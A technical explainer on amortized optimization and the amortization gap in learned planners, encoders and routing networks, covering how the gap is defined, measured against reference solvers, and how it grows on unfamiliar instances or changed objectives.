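# Amortized Optimization and the Amortization Gap in Learned Planners

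## Solving each problem afresh, or learning to predict the solution

Amortized optimization means training a neural network to predict the solutions of optimization problems. Direct optimization instead solves each new problem at run time, by searching or iterating. Much of machine learning uses amortization. For example, image models, robot controllers and chess programs all contain networks that output in one pass what a slower procedure would otherwise have to compute.

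An ordinary navigation program stores a street map with a length for every street, and searches it from scratch for the shortest route each time someone asks for directions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a planner that predicts the route instead. Working from records of taxi rides, they computed shortest routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a string of compass directions. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on 2.9 million of these strings to predict the next direction, without giving it a street map. For pairs of origin and destination that were missing from the training data, 97% of the routes it produced were the true shortest path.

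On everyday trips, a customer could hardly tell the two planners apart, but they differ in how much computation they need and in how they behave when the problem changes.

### The formal set-up

Write x for the instance, the one problem at hand: an origin and a destination, a chess position, an image to encode. Write y for a candidate solution, and f(y; x) for the objective, the function that scores candidates. If the objective is a loss, smaller is better, and the solution is

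y∗(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x)

which is just the y that makes f smallest for this x. If the objective is a reward, where larger is better, one puts a minus sign in front of it and the rest stays the same. For the route planner, f is the length of the route y, and only routes that really connect the two points in x count as candidates.

The solution y∗ is a function of the instance x. A direct solver computes y∗(x) for one x at a time and carries nothing over to the next, so it repeats work when nearby instances have similar solutions. They often do; for example, the best routes from two neighboring corners usually share most of their turns. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the general remedy, which is to draw many instances from some distribution p(x) and train a network with weights θ so that its output ŷ(x) comes close to y∗(x). The trained network is a learned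 map from instances to predicted solutions.

The distribution p(x) matters because training reduces errors on the instances that are common under p(x), but doesn't guarantee good results on the others. Even on common instances, the output is usually slightly worse than the best answer of the same form for that single instance. The amortization gap is the size of this difference.

Amos mostly restricts the theory to solutions made of real numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints. The definitions also apply to discrete solutions, such as routes and chess moves, but some of the training methods don't, because they need gradients, which don't exist between discrete choices.

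### Two ways to train the map

The obvious way is to run a slow solver on many instances, keep the answers, and train the network to reproduce them. This is regression, and with a squared distance the training loss is

L_reg = average over x of ‖ŷ(x) − y∗(x)‖²

The taxi network belongs here. Its outputs are discrete, so training raised the probability of the correct next turn instead of reducing a distance. Amos treats such losses as an extension of the same idea.

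The other way needs no solved examples. The network proposes an answer, f scores it, and training makes the average score better:

L_obj = average over x of f(ŷ(x); x)

The slope of f at the proposed answer gives the direction in which that answer should move. The chain rule converts this into a change in the weights, using the derivative of the network's output with respect to θ. Amos points out that if there is only one instance and the network's weights are simply its answer, training on L_obj is ordinary gradient descent on f, which is direct optimization. So the amortized version takes the step that would have improved one answer and applies it to weights that every instance shares.

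The two losses can penalize the same mistakes differently. For example, f = y₁² + 100y₂² has its minimum at (0, 0). Regression penalizes the answers (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally because both are at distance 1 from the minimum, but f is 1 at the first and 100 at the second. Regression can also fail when an instance has several equally good solutions. If half the training examples steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the output with the smallest squared error is their average, which hits the obstacle. Training on f avoids this problem because steering to either side gives a low value of f. However, f must be fast enough to evaluate repeatedly and usually needs a usable slope, and the network can settle into a local optimum that a good set of solved examples would have helped it avoid.

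Regression and training with L_obj also differ in a way that matters when the objective changes. Training by regression may never use f. The taxi network was trained on routes, and nothing in its data shows that length was the criterion for choosing them. Training with L_obj does at least use the objective.

### Fully and semi-amortized maps

Neither loss settles what happens after training. Amos calls a map fully amortized if it takes in x and outputs a solution without evaluating f at all. A semi-amortized map does evaluate f at run time, typically by starting from a prediction and improving it step by step:

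yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − α∇f(yₜ₋₁; x)

The starting point y₀ is learned, ∇f is the slope of the objective with respect to the solution, and α sets the size of each step. The improvement doesn't have to use the slope. In one version of POPLIN, a robot-control method that the tutorial covers, a network proposes a sequence of actions, and a controller then improves the sequence by sampling variations and keeping the better ones.

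Amos distinguishes semi-amortized maps from warm-starting. Training a semi-amortized map usually takes account of the later improvement steps, so the network learns a starting point from which those steps work well. A warm start comes from a network trained as if its output were final. This difference affects solution quality, but both methods evaluate f at run time.

The main reason to give that up is speed. The tutorial's main example is the variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The instance is an image, and the solution is a probability distribution over codes. The objective is a score, the evidence lower bound, which rises when the codes rebuild the image well and falls as the distribution strays from a fixed default. A network called the encoder predicts this distribution. On a batch of 1,024 images of handwritten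 digits, the encoder took about 0.4 milliseconds, while solving the same problems from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds, a speed-up that Amos puts at 25,000 times.

The comparison used Adam, a general-purpose gradient method, so the figure is a ratio to that baseline. A solver built for the particular problem might do much better than Adam. Amos concedes that amortized methods typically can't match the standard algorithms when a task needs very accurate solutions.

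### Policies and value functions

Planning enters through reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. At each step the system is in some state s and takes an action a, and the environment returns a number r(s, a), the reward. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Because an action now affects which rewards are available later, the natural way to score a policy is by everything that follows. That is the job of the value function:

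V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards the policy collects from s onwards, and E is the average over chance. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one if γ is 0.99, and almost nothing if γ is 0.9. The formulas in Amos omit the discount, which amounts to setting γ to 1. A related function, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], gives the value of taking action a first and then following the policy from the next state, s′.

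In terms of the scheme above, the state is the instance, the action is the solution, and the objective to minimize is −Q. A direct optimizer would search for the action with the highest Q in every state. A policy network predicts that action instead, and is usually a fully amortized map. Familiar algorithms differ in the loss they use to train the policy. Behavioral cloning trains it to copy an expert's actions, which is regression. The deterministic policy gradient and its descendants adjust the network to raise Q(s, π(s)), which is training on the objective.

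Amos timed a policy of this kind on a simulated humanoid. The policy takes 45 numbers describing the body's state and chooses 17 torques. It handled 1,000 states in 0.65 milliseconds, roughly 1,000 times faster than running Adam on each state. Amos judged the actions by a learned Q, though, and an action that scores well on it doesn't necessarily make the humanoid walk better.

That caveat points to a second layer of prediction. In practice Q is a trained network too. What it amortizes is the long sum of future rewards, which one would otherwise have to estimate by simulating many futures. Training relies on the fact that the values of successive steps must be consistent with each other:

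Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the policy's action in s′. This is the Bellman equation, and the network learns by shrinking the difference between the two sides. The policy therefore predicts the best action according to Q, and Q predicts the reward. If Q is wrong somewhere, a stronger optimizer can actually make matters worse, because it is better at finding the actions that Q overrates. And both the reward and the discount factor have gone into the weights of Q. Change either one, and Q describes the returns of a task that nobody is setting any more.

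### Where the word comes from

To amortize a cost is to spread it out over time. Amortized optimization spreads the computation used in training over the network's later uses. If training takes computation C, the solver takes c per instance and the network takes n, the network breaks even after C / (c − n) instances. At 8 seconds a batch, an encoder that needed ten hours of training would break even after about 4,500 batches. Amos notes that outside the standout applications, training the network often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have.

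The term came into use in probabilistic inference, which means working out which unseen causes probably lie behind an observation. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) described algorithms that do more computation upfront so that a wide range of later queries run quickly. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) argued that human brains do something similar. It noted that standard inference algorithms are memoryless, so they repeat all the work when given the same query twice. In one experiment, 146 people judged which officers in a chain of command had defected. Their answers to a complex question were partly predictable from their own answers to a simpler question contained in it, but only if the simpler question came first. The correlation was modest (0.28), though a second experiment also found that people responded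 faster when they had earlier work to reuse.

Researchers used amortization before it had that name. Amos reports that people often trace the encoder to the Helmholtz machine, a 1995 model, and researchers in reinforcement learning developed amortized policies without using the word. Variational autoencoders arrived in 2014, and Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman, in *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, extended the strategy to programming languages that can represent any computable probability distribution. Amos's tutorial put inference, control and reinforcement learning under one definition. In 2025, *Iterative Amortized Inference* applied the term to learned optimizers, which are networks that help train other networks, and to in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its input.

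### When the objective changes

The break-even calculation holds only if the objective stays fixed. If the objective changes, the model must be retrained, and the instances already solved do not count toward offsetting the compute used for retraining.

This differs from an instance shift, in which the problems are unfamiliar but f stays the same. Vafa and colleagues produced an instance shift by forcing detours on their taxi networks. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one. The goal was still to reach the destination. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-path network's routes were valid. This fell to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and to 8% with a 10% chance. Vafa and colleagues attributed the failures to an incoherent internal street map.

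*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) later found an accurate street map inside a related network, which Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks through the same streets. The network's illegal turns came mostly from interference between overlapping representations of intersections, which made it lose track of its position on unfamiliar routes. This finding may not carry over to the shortest-path network, which was much more fragile. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three turns in four were random detours.

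In an objective change, the world's rules stay the same but the standard for a good solution changes. The streets, origin and destination are the same, but the customer now wants the quickest route, or the one with the fewest left turns. The searching planner can adapt immediately, because the same algorithm returns the quickest routes once travel times replace street lengths. The shortest-path network has no input for the new objective, since it takes only the two endpoints and the turns so far.

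The searching planner is retargetable, meaning that it can competently pursue a new objective when someone replaces the objective and nothing else. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* gives a physical version of this test, asking whether a microscopic change can leave a system still optimizing, but towards a different target. A robot that carries a vase to a chosen spot passes, since changing a few memory registers changes the spot, while a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley fails. A tree is somewhere in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genetic code in all of its cells at once. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes using retargetability for AI safety by finding the retargetable search process inside an AI system and pointing it at a goal that people have chosen, which only works if the system contains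 such a process.

A trained network may be retargetable in some respects and not in others. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in the random-walk network's internal activity that shifts its routes between extreme wandering and shortest-path behavior. But a preference for directness is very different from a preference for few left turns, and we should not assume that a ready-made control exists for every objective someone might want.

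How a map trained for one objective behaves when the objective changes should depend largely on how the system represents the objective. It can be fixed in the weights, as in the taxi network. It can be an input, with x including a description of what to optimize. Or the system can evaluate it at run time, as a search does and as a semi-amortized map does after its first guess. The semi-amortized map's improvement steps will follow the new objective without retraining, although they still start from a guess fitted to the old one.

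## The amortization gap and how it is measured

Without measuring the amortization gap, nobody can tell how much of a planner's failure under a new objective comes from the change in objective. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) introduced the standard way to measure the gap. It studied variational autoencoders, the image-compressing models from Amos's timing test, and split the encoder's error into a part that comes from the form of its answers and a part that comes from amortization.

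### Splitting an encoder's error

A variational autoencoder assumes each image x was generated from a short hidden code z, the latent variable. The model draws z from a simple fixed distribution p(z), the prior, and a network called the decoder turns z into probabilities for the pixels, p(x | z). Encoding an image means working backwards from x to the codes that could have produced it. The exact answer is the posterior, p(z | x), which gives the probability of each code given the image.

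Computing the posterior requires p(x), the total probability that the model assigns to the image. This is an integral over all possible codes, and evaluating it requires far too much computation. The encoder therefore outputs an approximation q(z | x) with a convenient form, usually a factorized Gaussian. A factorized Gaussian has a separate bell curve for each number in the code, so the encoder only has to output a mean and a variance for each one.

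The evidence lower bound (ELBO) scores the approximation:

L[q] = E[log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)]

Here E averages over codes drawn from q, and p(x, z) = p(x | z)p(z) is the joint probability of code and image. The joint probability also equals p(z | x)p(x). Substituting this, and moving log p(x) out of the average because it doesn't depend on z, gives

log p(x) = L[q] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(z | x) − log p(z | x) over codes drawn from q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. So L[q] cannot exceed log p(x), the true optimum for this image, and equals it only when q is the true posterior.

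Now let q* be the best distribution of the permitted form for this one image. Subtracting L[q*] and adding it back gives the split:

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The first bracket is the approximation gap. If the posterior has two peaks, for example, even the best single bell curve cannot match it. The second bracket is the amortization gap. A better bell curve exists for this image, but the encoder, which uses the same weights for all images, did not produce it.

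### What the measurements found

To find q*, Cremer and colleagues optimized the mean and variance directly for each image, using Adam and starting from the prior's values rather than the encoder's output. After every 100 steps they averaged the last 100 ELBO values, and they stopped once ten averages in a row had failed to beat the best so far. Because this was slow, they used only 1,000 images from each of the two easier datasets and 100 from the hardest.

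They could not compute log p(x) exactly either, so they took the higher of two lower bounds on it. A check on simulated images suggested that the bounds were accurate to about 0.1 nat on the easier datasets and 1 nat on the hardest. (A difference of one nat in log-probability is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) The amortization gap doesn't depend on log p(x), so this uncertainty affects only the approximation gap. However, if the optimizer stops before it reaches the true q*, the measured amortization gap comes out too small and the approximation gap too large.

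These are the results for encoders that output factorized Gaussians, in nats per image:

| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization gap with a larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| 3-bit CIFAR (simplified color photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 | not tested |

Amortization accounts for 48% of the total error on the digits and 72% on the photographs. Cremer and colleagues concluded that improving the encoder would probably help more than making the distributions more flexible. Widening the encoder's hidden layers from 200 units to 500 reduced the amortization gap, while the approximation gap stayed about the same on the digits and rose slightly on the clothing.

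The approximation gap is small partly because the decoder trains together with the encoder and can learn posteriors that a Gaussian fits well. When Cremer and colleagues trained a digit model with a more flexible family of distributions, the best factorized Gaussian for that model fell 24.6 nats short of log p(x), compared with 1.43 nats for the model trained with Gaussians. Training a chess or navigation planner has no similar effect, because it doesn't change the rules of the game or the street map.

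The flexible distributions also unexpectedly reduced the amortization gap. With the decoder held fixed, a deliberately crude encoder with no hidden layers had a gap of 43.22 nats on the digits. Switching its output to a flexible form reduced the gap to about 13 nats, because the extra parameters partly made up for the encoder's simplicity. An improvement that seems to come from a better form of answer may therefore come from a better mapping from inputs to answers.

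All of these figures come from training images. On held-out clothing images, Cremer and colleagues found roughly the same approximation gap, but the encoder had overfitted more than the decoder. The larger encoder overfitted especially badly. Its model gave the held-out images about the same probability as a model with a flexible distribution did, but its ELBO was significantly lower.

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, took this as a reason to restrict the encoder. They added noise to its inputs during training, which forces it to give similar outputs for similar images. On test images, the total gap (approximation plus amortization) fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats for digits and from 28.90 to 23.40 for silhouettes of objects, but rose from 12.03 to 12.56 for handwritten characters from many alphabets. They also defined the gaps as averages over a dataset,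 which is appropriate because a gap depends on both the network and the instances, and can be much larger on unfamiliar kinds of instances.

### When the network lacks information

More training or a larger network can't help if the input leaves out something the answer depends on. Instances that differ only in the missing information must share one answer, and Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, called the resulting loss the conditioning gap. In their example, a missing yes-or-no fact determines which of two well-separated places the right distribution is in. The best shared answer under the ELBO is a narrow peak between them that barely overlaps with either. This is the same failure as averaging left and right around an obstacle, but it happens here even though training uses the objective.

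Information can also be lost inside the network. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) quantifies the resulting error in a case where the exact answer is available. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Given n measured points, called the context, it yields an exact prediction and an exact error bar at any new point, in time that grows as n³. A neural process is a network that learns to predict the same quantities in time proportional to n. It encodes each point separately, combines the codes into one summary and computes its prediction from that summary.

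The usual way to combine the codes is to average them. Young proved, for a simplified class of neural processes, that with averaging the amortization gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of context points, n, grows. If the network instead averages the products of pairs of features within each code (second-order aggregation), the gap shrinks as 1/n². Numerical tests with an idealized encoder gave fitted rates of n^−0.81 and n^−1.75, roughly matching these predictions. The gap with plain averaging was five times as large as with second-order aggregation at 50 points, and fifty times as large at 500.

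Averaging the encoder's features over the measured points can discard information needed to compute the posterior variance. Suppose the only feature is √2·cos(πx), where x is the point's location between 0 and 1. The feature takes opposite values at 0.10 and 0.90, so it averages to zero over that pair, and the same is true of 0.45 and 0.55. But it is large in magnitude at the first pair and close to zero at the second, so measuring the first pair is much more informative. The correct posterior variance is 0.30 for the first pair and 0.94 for the second, but a network that receives only the average must give the same answer for both. The squares of the feature would distinguish the two pairs.

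Young calls this an amortization gap, but it is close to what Bayer and colleagues call a conditioning gap, because the summary discards information needed to compute the answer. More training would not help. The remedy is a different architecture, although changing the architecture does not always reduce the gap. With eight features and 50 points, the two ways of averaging had the same gap.

### The part of the error that averaging removes

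Exact formulas like Young's are rarely available. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure part of the error without knowing the right answer. A prior-data fitted network takes a whole table of examples as input and predicts the label of a new row in one pass. It learns to do this from many synthetic tables. Its target is the prediction that exact Bayesian reasoning would give if real tables were generated the same way as the synthetic ones.

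Suppose K such networks, trained independently, give predictions q₁, …, q_K, and let q̄ be their average. For a target distribution p,

average of KL(p ‖ qₖ) = KL(p ‖ q̄) + Δ

The left side is the error of a typical network. The first term on the right is the shared error, which remains after averaging. Δ is the removable error, which is never negative. If the right probability is 50% and two networks predict 40% and 60%, their average is right, so all of the error (about 0.02 nats) is removable. If both predict 60%, all of the error is shared.

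Δ is the amount by which the averaged prediction scores better than a typical member, so one can estimate it from labeled synthetic tables without knowing p. Measuring the shared part still requires p or a good substitute, because two networks can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

Beyond about 10,000 synthetic tables, more training data barely reduced the disagreement between networks. The error due to limited data kept falling at roughly the expected rate, but for one architecture the share of real test cases on which two networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Hülskamp and colleagues think the remaining disagreement is on inputs that are rare in training and so contribute little to the loss. Averaging four to eight networks improved the log score by 1.7–3.1% on tables within the training range.

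The error was also unevenly spread across inputs. In a simpler setting, where long random simulation could approximate the right answer, the worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60–66% of the error when tables had 64 examples, and more than 80% when they had 1,024 or more. The average gap can therefore be small even when the error is large on a minority of inputs, and a planner may encounter several such inputs in a single plan.

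### From encoders to planners

The split works for any objective. Let f be a loss, ŷ the network's answer, y† the best answer of the same form, and y∗ the true optimum. Then

f(ŷ) − f(y∗) = [f(y†) − f(y∗)] + [f(ŷ) − f(y†)]

A network that outputs routes or chess moves can usually express every legal answer, so y† is as good as y∗ and the amortization gap is the entire error. A robot policy that outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions can have both gaps, as an encoder can.

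In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) measured the amortization gap for policies of this kind on simulated walking and running robots. The objective was the learned Q plus a bonus for varied actions. At 100 random states, they ran extra gradient ascent on the mean and variance of the policy's actions and recorded how much the objective improved. The gaps were small relative to the objective and had almost no effect on the trained policies' performance. More accurate optimization did help during training, apparently because the robots then explored more valuable actions.

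Marino and colleagues warn that the learned Q network may be biased, and that separately trained methods have different Q networks, which makes their gaps hard to compare. An encoder's ELBO doesn't have this problem because one can evaluate it directly from the model.

The gap at one decision is also not the cost of a whole plan. That total cost is the regret. On a street map, a wrong turn might make the best remaining route 200 meters longer than it had to be, and the total excess length is the sum of these costs over all the turns. In the notation of value functions, with V∗ and Q∗ the values under perfect decisions from then on and no discount,

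regret = E[Σₜ (V∗(sₜ) − Q∗(sₜ, aₜ))]

The sum is over the states the planner itself reaches. If its mistakes lead to unfamiliar states, where it makes more mistakes, a gap measured on an expert's states will understate the regret.

### Reference solvers and their budgets

V∗ and Q∗ are known exactly only for small problems. Planning a thousand deliveries with many vehicles, for example, is usually too hard to solve to proven optimality. Researchers instead let a slower method, the reference solver, stand in for the optimum. *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (2025) uses a typical formula:

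gap = 100 × (z − z_ref) / z_ref

Here z is the cost of the best solution the learned method finds within a stated time budget, and z_ref is the cost of the reference solver's solution. The reference solver is LKH for single tours and HGS for fleets of vehicles. Both are heuristic solvers, so they search for good routes but don't guarantee the best one.

The real shortfall from the optimal cost z∗ is (z − z_ref) + (z_ref − z∗), and only the first term is measurable. If the best route is 100 km, the reference route is 102 km and the network's route is 101 km, the measured gap is about −1% even though the network's route is 1% too long. In *Neural Cluster First, Route Second* (2026), for example, a learned routing method beat LKH on 174 individual instances, although its average gap was 2.732%. For some of its baselines, the same paper ran HGS for 240 seconds per 100 customers, or 40 minutes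 for a problem with 1,000. A shorter run could have produced worse reference routes, which would have made the learned method seem better.

Hülskamp and colleagues had the same problem outside planning. Their reference pooled 24 long simulations for each task, but on some tasks with very large tables it became so uncertain that the network predicted better. Part of the apparent decline in the gap came from the reference getting worse.

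The measured gap depends on how often the planners replan, as well as on the search budget. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned planner with the cross-entropy method, a search that samples many action sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again around them. Both planned with the same learned model of the world. The search used 45,000 predicted steps per plan (300 sequences of five steps, over 30 rounds), and the learned planner used 20. On a task that involves pushing a block to a target, the search succeeded 34% of the time when it replanned after every step of the plan, and 90% when it replanned after every five. The learned planner succeeded 94% of the time when replanning after every step, 60 points ahead of the search, and 88% when replanning after every five, about level with it.

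The 34% may be due to the planner's objective, and is probably not due to too little search. Bansal and colleagues describe a problem with planners whose objective is to be at the goal at the end of the plan. Each replanning moves the deadline back, so the robot keeps approaching the goal but delays arriving. If that happened here, the search optimized its objective well enough, but the objective didn't match success at the task. Comparing success rates mixes this mismatch with the amortization gap. So does comparing playing strength in chess, which researchers usually state in Elo points, a rating based on game results.

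A planner's gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the solver, its budget and its other settings. The budget is easier to compare across machines when it is measured by the number of candidates evaluated rather than by time. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) measures budgets this way and looks for reduced budgets that keep the success rate within two percentage points of full planning, which is itself a chosen budget.

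Comparing two methods directly does not require knowing the optimum. In *Revisiting Learning to Delegate*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same starting routes and the same amount of time, and measured the percentage by which each reduced the cost. The methods only chose which routes to improve next, and a conventional solver improved them. On one set of 500-customer problems, with LKH as the solver, a selection rule written by a language model saved 0.51 percentage points more than a trained network. With HGS as the solver and a version of the network trained for it, the advantage was 0.04 points, indistinguishable from zero.

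## How the gap grows on unfamiliar problem instances

The average gap can rise when the mix of instances changes, even if the network and the objective stay the same. This can happen when a chess network is given unusual positions or a learned optimizer is given a new kind of task. A planner with a new objective also tends to reach new situations, so it helps to know how large a gap unfamiliar instances alone can produce.

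### A bound from frequencies

Let g(x) be the amortization gap on instance x, p(x) the frequency of x in training, and p′(x) its frequency in use. Suppose that no instance is more than C times as frequent in use as in training, so that p′(x) ≤ C·p(x) for every x. Then

Σ p′(x) g(x) ≤ C · Σ p(x) g(x)

The left side is the average gap in use, and the sum on the right is the average gap on the training distribution. If the training average is 0.02 and C is 5, the average gap in use is at most 0.10.

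The inequality requires g to be non-negative, so it doesn't strictly apply to gaps measured against a heuristic solver, which can be negative. The training average must also be computed on fresh instances drawn from p, since overfitting makes the gap on the actual training examples look too small.

Hülskamp and colleagues use the exact identity behind this bound. The average changes by the covariance, over the training distribution, between g(x) and the ratio p′(x)/p(x). So the gap grows if the network handles the instances that become more common badly, and otherwise it can shrink. For their own networks, on tables with 64 examples, the worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60–66% of the error. If only those inputs occurred in use, C would be 10 and the average error would rise 6.0- to 6.6-fold, compared with the bound of 10-fold.

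If an instance never occurs in training, p(x) is zero and no value of C is large enough. The detours in Vafa and colleagues' taxi experiment produced such instances. Every training route was a shortest path, so a sequence of turns with a real detour never appeared in training, even though each of its streets did.

### A bound from distances

When only one instance matters and instances are made of real numbers, the frequency bound is useless because any single instance has probability zero in training. Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026) proved a bound that uses distance instead of frequency in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*.

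Suppose a scientist has a simulator that turns parameters θ (the growth rate of a tumor, say) into artificial data. The scientist also has real data with numerical summaries s_y, and wants the posterior over the parameters, π(θ | s_y). Neural posterior estimation draws many values of θ from a prior, simulates data from each, and trains a network q(θ | s) to give high probability to the θ that produced each simulated summary s. Training minimizes the average loss over all simulations, but the scientist needs a low loss at s_y. The amortization gap at s_y is the network's expected loss there minus the lowest expected loss the same network could reach if it were trained only for s_y.

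Let d be the distance from a simulated summary s to s_y, and let w(s) be the weight that the simulation gets in training, scaled to average 1. Then

gap(s_y) ≤ 4C₁E[w·d] + 2C₂√E[w·d²] + 2C₃E[w·d^κ]

where E averages over the training simulations. C₁ and C₂ measure how quickly the network's log-probabilities change as s changes, and the lemma assumes that they change at most in proportion to distance. C₃ comes from a second assumption, that the true posterior at s differs from the posterior at s_y by at most a multiple of d^κ.

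The proof compares the trained network with the network that has the lowest loss at s_y. Training minimized the weighted average loss, so the trained network does at least as well on that average. It can therefore be worse at s_y only if the loss at s_y differs from the average loss for at least one of the networks, and by no more than the sum of the two differences. Both differences are small if the simulations that carry most of the weight in training are close to s_y.

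Kelly and colleagues require κ to be greater than 1. Taken literally, this is very restrictive, because it makes the posterior flat to first order at s_y and so rules out a posterior whose mean moves steadily with the data. But the proof still works with κ = 1, a much more ordinary assumption. The lemma also assumes that training has found the true minimum of the weighted loss, and its constants depend on the trained network, so it is more useful for designing the training set than for computing a gap.

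As a guide, it implies that even a few distant simulations can do a lot of harm. Suppose 99% of simulations lie at distance 1 from the real data and 1% at distance 1,000. The average distance is about 11, and the root-mean-square distance in the second term is about 100. Giving the distant 1% zero weight reduces both distances to 1.

Kelly and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the weights. The first trains random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict θ from s, then gives more weight to simulations that the trees group with the real data. The second repeatedly discards the simulations furthest from the real data and generates new ones near those that remain. Neither biases the target, because weights that depend only on s don't change the proportions of different θ among simulations with the same s.

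Reweighting can't help if the simulator can't produce anything like s_y. For this case, Kelly and colleagues add a robust step, which treats the real summaries as a corrupted version of summaries the simulator could have produced, samples plausible uncorrupted versions, and gives those to the network.

This kind of bound is less useful for planners, because a small change in the problem often causes a large change in the best plan. For example, closing one bridge barely changes the description of a street map, but it can change the entire best route.

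### What reweighting achieved

In the first experiment, the model was a Weibull distribution, a standard family for positive quantities, with an unknown shape parameter. Kelly and colleagues contaminated 5% of the data with mostly negative values, so the smallest observation was one the model could not produce. The broad prior caused a second problem, since some of its shapes generate variances that are larger than the rest by many orders of magnitude. Every method had 20,000 simulations per dataset, and the results are averages over 100 datasets:

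| Training method | Error in the shape (target 0.789) | 95% intervals that contained the target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.01 | 0% |
| Robust step only | 5.29 | 30% |
| Reweighting only (forests) | 0.40 | 19% |
| Reweighting (forests) and robust step | 0.07 | 85% |
| Reweighting (discarding) and robust step | 0.09 | 98% |

In a second experiment, on six interacting time series with a small drift that was excluded from the model, reweighting alone again reduced the error but left the network's estimates wrong and overconfident. The true noise level was 0.1. Standard training gave an error of 0.49, the same as guessing from the prior. Reweighting by discarding reduced the error to 0.07, but only 15% of the intervals contained the true value. Adding the robust step reduced the error to 0.00, and every interval contained the true value.

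On real tumor measurements from four mice, forest weights with the robust step gave the best fit, or tied for it, for every mouse. The discarding method with the robust step fitted the data from two of the mice worse than standard training did. None of these experiments measures the amortization gap alone, because the errors also reflect the faulty model. Training a network around one dataset also loses much of the benefit of amortization, because the next dataset may need new weights and new training.

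### When the training prior is wrong

A network with no amortization error can still make poor predictions. Suppose a network learns to predict coin flips from simulated coins that land heads between 50% and 60% of the time, and is then given thousands of flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Exact Bayesian inference under the training prior predicts 60%. A network that matches this prediction has no amortization error but is 0.23 nats from the truth. A network that predicts 70% has an amortization error of 0.02 nats but is only 0.12 nats from the truth.

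Hülskamp and colleagues make this separation for prior-data fitted networks. They compare a network with an oracle that is given the process behind each real table, and split the shortfall into amortization error, prior error, and context error, which arises because even exact reasoning leaves uncertainty when a table has few rows. Part of the prior error can be negative, as with the 70% prediction. However, their formula measures amortization error under the training prior, so any growth due to the shift counts as prior error. Measuring that growth directly requires comparing the network with exact reasoning on the shifted inputs.

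They did this in the simpler setting where long simulation approximates the exact answer. They multiplied the input features by 1.5, 2 or 3 and kept the labeling rule unchanged, so the exact Bayesian answer under the training prior was still the right target. For tables with 64 or more examples, the gap between the network and the simulation grew with the multiplier. With 4,096 examples, it was larger than the gap between the simulation and an oracle that knew the labeling rule. Every one of these inputs was possible in training, but the frequency bound does not apply. The features originally followed a standard normal distribution, and tripling them makes a value of 6 about 3 million times as common. This ratio grows without limit for more extreme values, so no finite C exists.

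Nobody can compute the exact answer for real tables, so Hülskamp and colleagues measured how much eight independently trained networks disagreed. They used 30 datasets within the range of the training prior and 38 that had too many features, rows or classes, or whose test rows came from a later period or different groups. The median divergence between the networks' predictions was 0.0011 nats on the first set and 0.0043 on the second. The median share of cases where two networks chose different labels rose from 1.0% to 2.2%, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The two sets also differ in many ways besides their relation to the prior, but the extra disagreement is what one would expect if training leaves predictions undetermined on unfamiliar data.

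### Clustered cities

Routing problems have no prior error. The shortest tour of 100 cities is the same whichever maps were common in training, so the whole shortfall is due to amortization. Bae (2026), in *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain*, tested three networks that had learned to build tours on maps with uniformly scattered cities. Half of the test maps were uniform, and the other half had their cities in four tight clusters. The gaps are relative to LKH:

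| Network | Uniform maps | Clustered maps |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Model | 1.11% | 38.63% |
| SymNCO | 0.87% | 23.79% |
| POMO | 7.16% | 17.36% |

The two networks that did best on familiar maps did worst on clustered ones. POMO's gap on familiar maps was high, probably because the test sampled tours at random. When POMO built a tour from each starting city, as it usually does, its gap was 2.27% in a check on eight maps. But POMO's gap also rose by the fewest percentage points on clustered maps, so its high starting gap doesn't fully explain its robustness.

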